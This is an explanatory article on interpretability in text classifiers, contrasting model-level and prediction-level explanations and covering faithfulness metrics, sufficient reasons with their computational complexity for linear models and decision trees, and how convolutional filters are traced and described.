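# Model-level and prediction-level interpretability in self-explaining text classifiers

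## Explaining a classifier and explaining one of its outputs

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed set, as spam filters do with email and sentiment classifiers do with reviews. It learns from examples that people have labelled. It then gives each new text a probability for every label and outputs the most probable one. For example, a sentiment classifier with two labels, positive and negative, might give "negative" a probability of 0.90 for this customer review of a folding lamp: "Looks nice, but the hinge broke after two days. Avoid."

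A person can want to know why the classifier labelled the lamp review negative, or what it has learned about reviews in general. A fair answer to the first question might be that the classifier relied on "broke" and "Avoid". An answer to the second might list every word that pushes a review towards "negative", and how strongly, and most of those words would not occur in the lamp review.

In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) distinguish two tasks. *Model interpretability* starts from a trained model alone and aims to give a structured account of what it has learned. *Prediction interpretability* starts from a trained model and one example, and aims to show how the model reached its output for that example. They drew this distinction for a study of convolutional networks, which scan text for short word sequences. Much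 of the literature calls model-level explanations "global" and prediction-level explanations "local". Recent formal work keeps the same division. In *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), a local explanation gives a reason for the output on one input, while a global one characterises the classifier's decision-making over a wider region, independent of any specific input.

The two levels serve different decisions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, separate trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In one of their examples, a classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. Explanations of single posts showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of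 the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. One such explanation is enough to discredit one output but not to judge the whole classifier. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on websites about the two subjects, its accuracy was 57.3%.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. A self-explaining classifier produces its explanation as part of making the prediction, whereas a separate procedure computes a post-hoc explanation afterwards. The best-known post-hoc procedure is LIME, from the same paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. It makes many copies of a text with random words deleted, records the classifier's output on each copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, which gives a weight to each of a handful of words. In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) combined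 the two distinctions into four categories and sorted 50 papers into them.

| | Prediction-level (local) | Model-level (global) |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-explaining** | Attention, the weights a network puts on words as it processes them (35 papers) | A decision tree or a list of rules that is itself the classifier (1 paper) |
| **Post-hoc** | LIME (11 papers) | A simpler model fitted to the classifier as a whole (3 papers) |

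The tally of 46 local papers to 4 global ones overstates the imbalance, because Danilevsky and colleagues set out to survey explanations that justify predictions, which favored local papers. They also observe that people who build rule-based models and decision trees seldom present them as explainability research, even though these models are globally explainable, and they suspect that this is an oversight of the field. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) still uses the same two axes, listing scope (global or local) and method (intrinsic or post-hoc) as the leading dimensions of an explanation.

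### Three things that go by the name "global"

In the most demanding sense, a "global" explanation describes the whole function from texts to labels. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) gives a small decision tree as the typical example, because a person can understand the whole tree and so explain every prediction it will make. Formal definitions vary in strictness. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines a global explanation as a pattern of features that guarantees or rules out a certain label across all possible inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) requires only a simple model that approximates the classifier well over the region of inputs that matters for the task.

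A more modest kind of model-level explanation describes individual components. Jacovi and colleagues explain a convolutional network this way. For each filter, a learned detector of short word sequences, they state which label it supports and which families of phrases activate it. These descriptions are model-level because they do not depend on any particular text. But a reader who has fifty of them still has to work out how the network combines the fifty scores to predict a single label.

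A classifier can also cite training data to explain a single prediction. SelfExplain, a neural classifier with two explanation layers, attaches phrases from its training texts to each output, and its paper calls these phrases a global explanation. They come from the whole training set, but they change with each input text and explain the output for that text. By the definitions of Jacovi and colleagues, this is a prediction-level explanation whose evidence comes from outside the input. Danilevsky and colleagues likewise place papers that explain by showing similar examples in their local categories.

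### Faithfulness, plausibility and the computation path

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether an offender will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

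A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing, so they would trust the classifier more often when it was right and make better decisions, even though the highlights were chosen at random.

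A classifier can show an explanation next to a label even though the explanation played no part in producing the label. Suppose a neural network turns the lamp review into a list of numbers and passes them to two output layers. One layer computes the label. The other, trained on explanations written by people, generates the sentence "Negative, because the hinge broke." If we replace that sentence with "Negative, because delivery was late," the label stays at 0.90, because the network doesn't use the sentence to compute it. The sentence lies off the computation path, the series of steps that produce the label. It may still be true of the classifier, but nothing in the design ensures that, and Jacovi and Goldberg hold that generated explanations of this sort come with no guarantee of faithfulness.

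Other designs compute the label from the explanation. In a two-stage classifier, one network selects some words and a second network sees only those words. The selection is a *rationale*, a part of the text that serves as the basis for the prediction, and changing it can change the label. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) treat such classifiers as inherently faithful because everyone can see which snippets the second network used. That is correct, but it doesn't explain why the first network selected those snippets. Danilevsky and colleagues describe the general problem as one of coverage. A system for solving mathematical word problems, for example, may show the operations that lead to its answer without explaining how it derived them from the words.

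The term "self-explaining" does not specify whether an explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction. Danilevsky and colleagues count a system that generates natural-language explanations, from a 2019 paper by Rajani and colleagues, as self-explaining. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, cite Rajani and colleagues' work from the same year as an example of *post-hoc* text generation.

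An explanation can be part of the computation that produces the label and still be inaccurate. Attention weights are part of that computation, since the network multiplies by them, but DeYoung and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that these weights do not in general explain predictions faithfully. They think the likely cause is that the network has already mixed information from different words before it applies the weights, so a heavy weight on "hinge" may really be a weight on "broke". LIME is not part of the computation, yet it can do well. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on classifiers that they had restricted to at most ten features per text, so that they knew which features mattered, and it recovered more than 90% of them. Those classifiers were simple, which limits how far the result generalizes. One can tell from the architecture whether an explanation is part of the computation,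 but faithfulness has to be measured. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want "inherently interpretable" models to be given the same tests as post-hoc methods.

### Scoring an explanation

The most common tests delete words and watch the probability. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores for a rationale, which *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still describes as widely adopted:

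comprehensiveness = p(label | text) − p(label | text without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(label | text) − p(label | rationale alone)

Suppose the rationale for the lamp review is "broke" and "Avoid". The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.40 with those words removed, and 0.85 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good results, because a faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and *low* sufficiency. Confusingly, the sufficiency score is lower when the rationale is more sufficient. A negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident when the rationale was removed.

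For methods that give every word a weight instead of selecting a few, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by weight and average the resulting changes in probability. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They also score a random ordering of the words, and the scores are hard to interpret without that baseline. On movie reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, attention reached 0.129 and 0.097, and the random ordering reached 0.058 and 0.330. Attention does about as well as LIME on sufficiency but is roughly midway between LIME and the random ordering on comprehensiveness.

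Deleting words can leave text that no customer would write, such as "Looks nice, but the hinge after two days", and the classifier's training data probably contained nothing like it. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) warns that calculating sufficiency can create inputs unlike the model's training data. Part of a fall in probability may then come from the odd text rather than the lost evidence.

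The scores can also favour different rationales. Imagine a longer review with two complaints, "the hinge broke" and "the switch melted", either of which is enough on its own to produce the label. Suppose the label's probability is 0.90 on the full review. If the rationale is the whole first complaint, the probability might be 0.88 on the rationale alone and 0.87 without it, which makes sufficiency 0.02 and comprehensiveness 0.03. If the rationale is just "broke" and "melted", the probabilities might be 0.75 and 0.40, which makes sufficiency 0.15 and comprehensiveness 0.50. The whole complaint is therefore better on sufficiency, but the two single words are better on comprehensiveness.

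Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity. Infidelity applies to word weights. It takes the change in output that the weights predict for an altered text, subtracts the change that actually occurs, squares the difference and averages over many alterations:

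infidelity = E[(φᵀI − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of weights, I the alteration, and s the classifier's score for the label. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incompletely specified requirement and that each measure fills the gaps differently. They do not conclude that two of the three measures must be wrong, but they expect whoever picks a measure to give a reason that fits the setting. This seems a fair description of the problem, though it offers little help to anyone comparing results across papers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds that metrics of this family are unsuitable for natural-language explanations.

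Deletion tests stay with one text and its damaged copies. Dasgupta and colleagues instead check an explanation against *other* texts. Let f(x) be the classifier's label for text x and e(x) the explanation that comes with it, and draw another text x′ from the texts that the classifier meets in practice. Their local measures are two probabilities:

consistency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x)

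sufficiency at x = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x is also true of x′)

Their example is a classifier that names the habitat in a photograph. If it labels one picture "savannah" because the picture contains a zebra, sufficiency measures how often other pictures with zebras also get that label, including a picture for which the stated reason was a baobab tree. For text, suppose the explanation of the lamp review is that it contains "broke". If 100 reviews in a collection contain the word and the classifier calls 92 of them negative, sufficiency is 0.92. If "broke" is the stated reason for 60 of those reviews and the classifier calls 57 of the 60 negative, consistency is 0.95. This sufficiency is a different quantity from the one in ERASER, and here higher is better. If it equals 1 over every possible text, the explanation is a *sufficient reason*, meaning that it fixes the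 label whatever the rest of the text contains.

Dasgupta and colleagues average each measure over all texts and call the results global consistency and global sufficiency. "Global" here refers to the averaging, so a system can get a high global score by explaining individual outputs well, even if it provides no model-level explanation.

Consistency and sufficiency were measured for four ways of highlighting words, using a linear classifier for movie reviews and a dataset of 10,433 documents. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. Anchors, a post-hoc method that searches for words that nearly guarantee the label, scored 0.54 and 0.61, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37 and 0.48. Highlighting every word scored zero on both, although by definition its true score is 1. No two reviews were identical, so no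 explanation occurred twice, and the estimator counts an explanation it has seen only once as zero. This presumably accounts for some of the shortfall in the other scores too.

The measures also depend on which texts the classifier receives. When Dasgupta and colleagues split a dataset of income records into two populations, Anchors was the most consistent of four methods on one population, and SHAP, another post-hoc method, was the most consistent on the other. Faithfulness measured in the laboratory may therefore not hold in deployment.

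Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In *forward simulation*, the person predicts the model's output for a given input. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the model's output for an edited version of that input. LIME displays a predicted probability, so anyone who sees the explanation of a test item can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore keep the explained items separate from the test items. They also compare against people who saw the same examples without explanations, and balance the items by whether the model was right, so that nobody can succeed by guessing the true label.

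Simulation can test explanations at both levels, since a person can study a printed rulebook as well as a highlighted sentence. Its relation to faithfulness is less clear. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that simulatability can be seen as a special case of faithfulness, but uses it to measure how useful explanations are. Replacing the people with a language model makes the test cheaper but adds a way for it to fail, because the language model can bypass the explanation (*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, 2026).

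### Whether a faithful summary explains each output

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME, they touch on whether a good model-level explanation would make prediction-level ones unnecessary. Some explanations can themselves make predictions, such as a small tree or a linear model, and fidelity is how closely those predictions match the classifier's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because features that matter across the whole model may not matter near one text, and vice versa.

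An explanation of one output does not necessarily explain the classifier. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a loan model in which income might be adequate to explain the decision on one applicant, yet have low relevance across all applicants because outcomes depend on how features interact.

Whether global fidelity implies local fidelity depends on what global fidelity means. If a summary gives the same output as the classifier on every possible text, it also does so on every text in any neighbourhood. The implication also holds for approximate agreement, provided that the gap stays below some limit on every text. But Jacovi and Goldberg describe the usual measure of fidelity as an accuracy score, which is an average, so a high score does not guarantee close agreement within a small region. If a summary disagrees with the classifier on a share δ of all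 texts, its error rate within a region that holds a share m of them can be as high as δ/m, up to a maximum of 1.

If a summary is right about the classifier on 95% of texts (δ = 0.05), its error rate can be as high as 10% over a region containing half of all texts, 25% over a region containing a fifth, and 100% over a region containing a twentieth or less. The neighbourhood of one review is a very small region, so the summary can be wrong throughout it. There is also no reason to expect the errors to be evenly spread. A summary which holds that "broke" means "negative" will tend to fail on reviews that say something never broke, and its 95% overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is right about one of those reviews.

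A simple model that predicts the same labels as a classifier also doesn't necessarily work the same way. Danilevsky and colleagues caution that a simple model fitted to a classifier may use a completely different mechanism to make its predictions. If "hinge" and "broke" nearly always occur together, a simple model that relies on one word will match nearly all the labels of a classifier that relies on the other, but it will misrepresent which word the classifier uses.

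LIME's own explanations rest on an average as well, only a more local one. The method chooses its linear model g by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over altered copies z of the text, where f(z) is the classifier's probability for the label and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. A linear model can have a small total error here and still misstate the output on the original text, which is one point among thousands.

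Some evidence suggests that the gap between the levels matters in practice. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model!* (2025) compares two ways of pooling prediction-level explanations into lists of important words, for a classifier that detects machine-written turns in dialogues. One pools over the whole dataset, and the other pools separately for each dialogue act, which is the job a turn does in the conversation, such as asking or thanking. The lists for single dialogue acts explained individual texts better than the dataset-wide lists did, with higher AOPC scores in every combination of dataset, class and pooling method (p < 0.05 throughout). Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed grading faithfulness by region of the input space, down to single inputs. A figure like 95% would have to be broken down in this way before anyone could rely on it to explain one review.

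## Linear and tree classifiers: a readable model whose single outputs still need explaining

Some classifiers need no summary, because a person can read the classifier itself. The simplest of them is a linear classifier over words. It holds one number, called a weight, for every word in its vocabulary. To label a text, it adds up the weights of the words that occur in the text and compares the sum with a threshold. Here is one for film reviews, with a vocabulary of five words:

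| Word | excellent | good | plot | dull | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The label is positive if the sum exceeds 0 and negative otherwise. Each word counts once no matter how often it occurs, and word order does not affect the label.

The table is a complete model-level explanation, since anyone who has it can work out the label of any review. It also yields prediction-level explanations. For example, a review that contains "excellent", "good" and "dull" but neither "plot" nor "refund" scores 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, so its label is positive, and the terms of the sum show what each word contributed. Both explanations are on the computation path and match the classifier exactly, so they cannot have the local errors of a summary.

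But we can't tell from the sum which facts about this review were enough to make it positive. For that we need a sufficient reason, which here can use only the presence or absence of any of the five words.

### What settles the label of one review

To test a candidate reason, we fix its features, set all the others to whatever lowers the score most, and check whether the score still exceeds 0. "Excellent present" is not sufficient on its own, because a review with "excellent", "dull" and "refund" scores 3 − 1 − 4 = −2. Neither is "refund absent", because a review whose only listed word is "dull" scores −1. The two together are sufficient, because a review that contains "excellent" and lacks "refund" scores at least 3 − 1 = 2. No other single feature or pair is sufficient, so this pair is the smallest sufficient reason. The closest alternative, "good present, refund absent", has a lowest score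 of 1 − 1 = 0.

Half of that reason is a word that the review does not contain, so highlighting cannot show it. Deletion tests don't reveal it either. If we delete everything except "excellent", the score is still 3, so the word looks sufficient by itself. But a sufficient reason must also hold when we add words, which deletion tests don't check.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that one can find the smallest reason for a linear classifier's output without trying combinations of features. For a positive label, the importance of a present word is its weight, and the importance of an absent word is its weight with the sign reversed. In the example, "refund absent" has importance 4, "excellent present" 3, "good present" 1, "plot absent" 0 and "dull present" −1. We fix features in descending order of importance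 until they guarantee the label. With nothing fixed, the lowest possible score is −5. Fixing "refund absent" raises it to −1, and fixing "excellent present" raises it to 2. Each feature with positive importance raises the lowest score by that importance, whichever others we have fixed, so no other set of the same size can raise it more.

The method is fast, but the reasons can be long. Suppose we add fifty mild words such as "slow" and "bland" to the vocabulary, each with weight −0.1. The review contains none of them, so it still scores 3. But the fifty words could subtract up to 5, so the smallest sufficient reason now has 24 features: "excellent present", "good present", "refund absent" and the absence of 21 of the fifty. With a realistic vocabulary, an exact reason may consist almost entirely of words that the reviewer didn't write.

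### What settles the label of every review

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define the model-level counterpart. A set of features is a *global sufficient reason* if fixing their values fixes the label on every possible text, whatever those values are. For the five-word classifier the set must include every word that can tip at least one review, and four of them can:

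| Word | A review without it | The same review with it |
|---|---|---|
| excellent | no listed words: 0, negative | 3, positive |
| good | no listed words: 0, negative | 1, positive |
| dull | "good": 1, positive | 0, negative |
| refund | "excellent": 3, positive | −1, negative |

"Plot" never changes a score, so these four are also enough. One review needed two features, and the guarantee for all reviews needs four.

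Every word with a non-zero weight can decide a review in this example, but that isn't true in general. If the weight of "dull" were −0.5, it would never decide a review. The other words can produce sums of −4, −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 and 4, and subtracting 0.5 never takes any of these from above 0 to 0 or below. To find out whether a word matters, we have to know which sums the other words can reach, and thirty other words have more than a billion combinations.

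### Tests that a decision tree did not need

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows a branch after each test until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label. The whole tree is the model-level explanation, and the path a text takes through it is the obvious prediction-level explanation.

A tree might first test for "excellent" and output "positive" if it is present. If it is absent, the tree tests for "good" and outputs "positive" if that is present and "negative" if not. A review with "good" but not "excellent" follows the path "excellent absent, good present". The presence of "good" alone guarantees the positive label, so the absence of "excellent" is not part of the reason. If the review had also contained "excellent", the label would still have been positive.

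A decision tree might output "positive" when a review contains both "great" and "acting", or both "clever" and "plot". If a review contains "great", "clever" and "plot" but not "acting", its path through the tree may test all four words, although "clever" and "plot" alone settle the label. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) use a tree of this form to introduce "explanation-redundant" paths, which test more features than the prediction needs. They prove that with more such pairs, a path can test every feature in the data when two would be enough, even if no node can be removed from the tree without losing accuracy.

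A redundant path is still a faithful record, since the tree did carry out every test on it, but it is misleading about which tests were needed. Faithfulness evaluations check for other kinds of failure.

Unneeded tests are also common. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two tools. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one tool's trees and 46.9% in the other's contained at least one unneeded test, which makes a path redundant. One of the datasets, spambase, consists of emails labelled as spam or not. The more accurate of its two trees (91%) had 72 paths, of which 76% were redundant. On average, a quarter of the tests on those redundant paths were unneeded. Of all possible combinations of feature values, 98% would follow a redundant path, though the share of actual emails could be quite different.

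*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) reports the same problem in trees built by a tool designed to keep them small and interpretable. In one tree, at least three of the five features on a path were redundant.

A program can remove the unnecessary tests from a path quickly. It goes through the tests one at a time and drops each one if the remaining tests still conflict with every path to the other label. In the small tree above, it can shorten "excellent absent, good present" to "good present", because "good present" alone conflicts with the only path to "negative", which is "excellent absent, good absent". The procedures that Izza and colleagues ran took between 0.06 and 0.29 seconds per tree on average, depending on the tool. No test can be dropped from the shortened path, but it may not be the smallest reason available. Some reasons use features that the path never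 tests.

### Which level is harder to compute

For a tree, finding *some* sufficient reason with no unnecessary features is easy, but finding the smallest one is hard. Complexity theory measures difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. A problem is in P if an algorithm solves it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of its size n, such as n². A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a program can check within such a bound. "Does this text have a sufficient reason of at most five features in this tree?" is in NP because the set of features is itself the evidence. A problem is in coNP if every "no" has evidence that can be checked that quickly. For example, whether a set of words is a global sufficient reason for a linear classifier is in coNP, because two reviews that agree on those words but receive different labels show that it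 is not.

The *complete* problems of a class are its hardest members, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists for NP or coNP, but nobody has proved it. Σ₂ᵖ and #P are thought to be harder still. Σ₂ᵖ contains problems that would be in NP if another program answered NP questions instantly, and #P contains problems of counting solutions instead of finding one.

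Barceló and colleagues used these classes to compare kinds of model on single predictions. Bassan and colleagues added the global versions and compared the two levels within each kind of model. They call one level harder than the other if its problem is complete for a class believed to be strictly larger. Their results for three questions follow.

| Question | Linear: one text / all texts | Tree: one text / all texts | Neural network: one text / all texts |
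|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P / coNP-complete | P / P | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason of at most k features? | P / coNP-complete | NP-complete / P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete / coNP-complete |
| With these features fixed, what share of inputs keeps the label? | #P-complete / #P-complete | P / P | #P-complete / #P-complete |

For linear classifiers, the first two questions are harder to answer at the model level. For trees and networks, the prediction level is harder, but only when looking for the smallest reason. Counting is equally hard at both levels for all three types of model.

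The linear result comes from the difficulty met with "dull". A word with a small weight matters only if the other weights can add up to a total just on one side of the threshold. Bassan and colleagues prove hardness by translating *subset-sum* into the global question. Subset-sum is the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

The global question is easy for trees because there is exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, whereas a single text can have exponentially many minimal reasons. If the label depends only on the features in a set A, and also only on those in a set B, then it depends only on the features that A and B share. A program can therefore start with all the features and remove any that aren't needed, in any order, and it will always end with the same set. To check whether a set suffices, the program pairs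 every positive leaf with every negative leaf and tests whether the two paths in each pair conflict on at least one feature in the set. This check is fast in a tree, since even 50 leaves of each kind give only 2,500 pairs.

Bassan and colleagues take the linear result as evidence that linear models lack global interpretability. That seems too strong, because the weight table fully describes the classifier, even though one particular fact about it is hard to compute. For trees, a global sufficient reason is easy to compute but tells a reader little. It lists features without showing which way each one pushes the label, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that such lists often include nearly every feature. Barceló and colleagues are more cautious. They do not claim that complexity is the right notion of interpretability, and they point out that the ranking of models changes with the question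 asked.

### Reasons that allow exceptions

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring an explanation to guarantee the label without exception. In the five-word classifier, a review that contains "excellent" is positive exactly when it lacks "refund". If 2% of reviews with "excellent" also contain "refund", the classifier labels the other 98% positive. For a reader who accepts 95% reliability, "excellent" alone is enough to explain the label, and highlighting can show it.

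The *local relevance* of a set of features K is what Dasgupta and colleagues call sufficiency, with the text's values on K as the explanation. *Global relevance* averages this over all texts:

relevance(K) = Pr(f(x) = f(z)), with x drawn at random and z drawn from the texts that agree with x on K

Suppose every word in the example is present in half of all reviews, independently of the others, and let K be "excellent" and "refund". Three of the four combinations of these two words determine the label. In the fourth, where both are absent, a quarter of reviews are positive (those with "good" and without "dull"), so two randomly chosen reviews have the same label with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. The global relevance of the pair is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.625)/4, or about 0.91. It is about 0.09 short of 1 because the label depends on "good" and "dull" when both words in K are absent.

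Local relevance can fall as K grows, but global relevance cannot. In the review with "excellent", "good" and "dull", fixing only "refund absent" gives a local relevance of 5/8. Also fixing "dull present", which is true of the review, lowers it to 1/2 because the added fact counts against the label. Adding "dull" to "refund" raises global relevance from 0.77 to 0.78.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that explaining a single prediction (the local level) can be computationally much harder than explaining the whole model (the global level). One task is to find the smallest set of features whose relevance reaches a chosen level, for a neural network or an ensemble of trees. At the global level, a program can start with no features and repeatedly add the one that raises relevance most. If the features are independent and a fixed dataset stands in for the distribution of inputs, the resulting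 set is at most a constant multiple of the smallest possible size. At the local level, no efficient method can guarantee any bounded multiple unless P = NP, even for a dataset of one text. Even for a single decision tree with independent features, finding a local set that reaches the chosen level and from which no feature can be dropped is NP-hard, while the global version is in P.

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* points out that a fixed dataset covers a negligible part of a large input space, and that adding one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. Its method assumes that features are independent and that every feature value has a nonzero probability. It queries the classifier on chosen inputs to estimate how much of the output depends on each combination of features, discards features with little influence, and exhaustively searches the rest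 for the best set of at most k features. With high probability, the relevance of that set is within a chosen margin of the best possible.

This method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs on neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, while the simpler one-at-a-time approach found it in 211. The simpler approach always came close, though, with a relevance at most 0.018 below the best. On five of the datasets, the new method took between 4 and 41 minutes to find sets of five features, while the simpler one took a fraction of a second.

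### Worst cases and real texts

A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on *every* classifier and text, but the problem may still be easy for a given one. Subset-sum, for example, is easy when the numbers are small integers, because a program can tabulate every sum they can reach. Suppose a linear classifier has 10,000 words, with weights rounded to two decimals and none larger than 5 in size. Its scores lie between −50,000 and 50,000 in steps of 0.01, so there are about ten million possible values, few enough for a computer to tabulate. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is likewise #P-complete for linear classifiers in general but fast when the weights are small integers, and that a program can always approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, neural networks allow neither fast exact counting with small integer weights nor efficient approximation.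 Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their framework.

The exact definitions also cover texts that nobody would write. A sufficient reason for a film review must account for a review that contains every negative word in the vocabulary at once, which is why the reason above includes the absence of 21 mild words. Probabilistic reasons avoid this only if the assumed distribution resembles real reviews. The positive results mostly assume independent features, but words are not independent. For example, "refund" is presumably much rarer in reviews that contain "excellent".

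The method in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* also scales poorly. With around 60 features, it takes several hours, and the classifier's output depends a little on so many features that none passes the filter, leaving the guarantee empty. Text classifiers usually have vocabularies of thousands of words.

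## Convolutional classifiers: what a filter detects and what it found in one text

A linear classifier over single words gives "good" the same weight in "not good" as in "very good". A convolutional classifier scores n-grams, which are short runs of neighbouring words (a trigram has three), so it can treat the two phrases differently.

The standard one-layer version works in four steps. It first replaces each word with an embedding, a learned list of numbers that tends to be similar for words with similar uses. Next, each filter slides along the text and scores every n-gram. A filter is also a learned list of numbers, as long as the embeddings of one n-gram laid end to end, and the score is the sum of the products of matching entries. The third step, max-pooling, keeps only the highest score that each filter gave anywhere in the text, or zero if that score is negative. Finally, a linear layer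 multiplies the pooled scores by a weight for each label and adds them up, and a function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities. For word embeddings wᵢ, n-grams of ℓ words and filters fⱼ:

uᵢ = [wᵢ; …; wᵢ₊ℓ₋₁]

Fᵢⱼ = ⟨uᵢ, fⱼ⟩

pⱼ = max(0, maxᵢ Fᵢⱼ)

o = softmax(Wp)

Filter j therefore adds Wₖⱼpⱼ to the total for label k. Since pⱼ comes from a single n-gram, we can trace a prediction back to at most one n-gram per filter. An n-gram's score is a sum with one term per word, so we can also trace the prediction to individual words. In a network that Jacovi and colleagues trained on Elec, a dataset of electronics reviews, one filter scores "still working perfect" at 1.58 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.42.

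*Interpretable Text Classification Using CNN and Max-pooling* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses these terms to give every word a value for every label. If the filters have no constant term, a word's value is its term multiplied by the filter's weight for the label, summed over all the filters whose top n-gram contains the word. When the network classifies "how long would it take to get from earth to mars?" as a question about a number, almost all of the value for that label comes from "how long". The paper supports the method with a handful of such examples and does not measure faithfulness.

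### N-grams that win by default

Max-pooling returns a top n-gram for every filter, even when the text contains nothing the filter detects. Jacovi and colleagues discuss a favourable review of a product that "fits perfectly" and "offers good protection". Their network has ten filters, six of which support the negative label. The top n-gram for one of these six was "good protection", and for two others it included "fits perfectly". A simple trace would list both phrases as evidence that the review is negative.

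The trace is correct in the sense that these scores add to the total for "negative". But a filter gets some score on almost any text, so a low score hardly distinguishes this review from others. Jacovi and colleagues therefore separate *deliberate* n-grams, which score high for their filter, from *accidental* ones, which are selected only because the rest of the text scored even lower.

To tell them apart, they first assign each filter a class, the label for which it has the largest weight. They then run the network on many texts and record each filter's pooled score together with the predicted label. The *purity* of a filter f at a threshold t is the share of its scores at or above t that occur when the network predicts the filter's class:

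purity(f, t) = (texts with p ≥ t whose predicted label is the class of f) / (texts with p ≥ t)

If a positive filter scores at least 2 on 400 reviews and the network labels 300 of them positive, the filter's purity at 2 is 0.75. Each filter needs its own threshold, which is the lowest score that reaches a chosen purity. In a review complaining that a product "sucked", the n-gram "sucked was not" passed its filter's threshold with a score of 2.89, while "work overall a" scored 3.59 on another filter and fell below that filter's threshold.

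Purity measures correlation with the predicted label, so a high value doesn't prove that the filter influenced the label. Jacovi and colleagues tested the thresholds more directly by setting every pooled score below its threshold to zero. On MR, a dataset of about 10,000 short movie-review snippets, thresholds set at a purity of 0.75 removed roughly 44% of the pooled scores, and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores, so it was evidently unnecessary.

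This is good evidence that most of the discarded n-grams were noise, but weaker evidence about any one review. Since accuracy changed, some predicted labels must have changed too, and for those reviews the shortened list of n-grams explains the altered network's output rather than the original's. Deploying the network with its thresholds in place would avoid the mismatch.

### What a filter responds to

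A filter can be described by its ideal input, which combines the highest-scoring word for each position, but the result may be a phrase nobody would write. For the filter that gave "still working perfect" 6.42, the ideal trigram is "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.00. Averaged over the filters of the Elec network, the best n-gram that Jacovi and colleagues found in real text scored 30% below the best possible one.

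Many of the words in the ideal n-grams are there by chance. "Crt" (a type of screen) has one of the highest terms in the first position of the same filter. If it rarely or never appears next to other high-scoring words, max-pooling will rarely select an n-gram containing it, so training will do little to correct its term. A description based on ideal inputs would therefore be misleading about how the filter behaves on reviews, even though it would describe the filter's arithmetic exactly. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone might exploit this difference by inserting odd n-grams to push filters beyond their usual range, but they did not try it.

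A filter can be described by the real n-grams that pass its threshold, grouped by which positions supply the score. One positive filter, trained on Yelp business reviews, had two such groups. The larger, with 83% of the n-grams, contains phrases such as "was super intriguing" and "also well worth", where the last word usually supplies most of the score. The other group, with 17%, contains phrases that begin with "go wrong", where the first two words supply most of the score.

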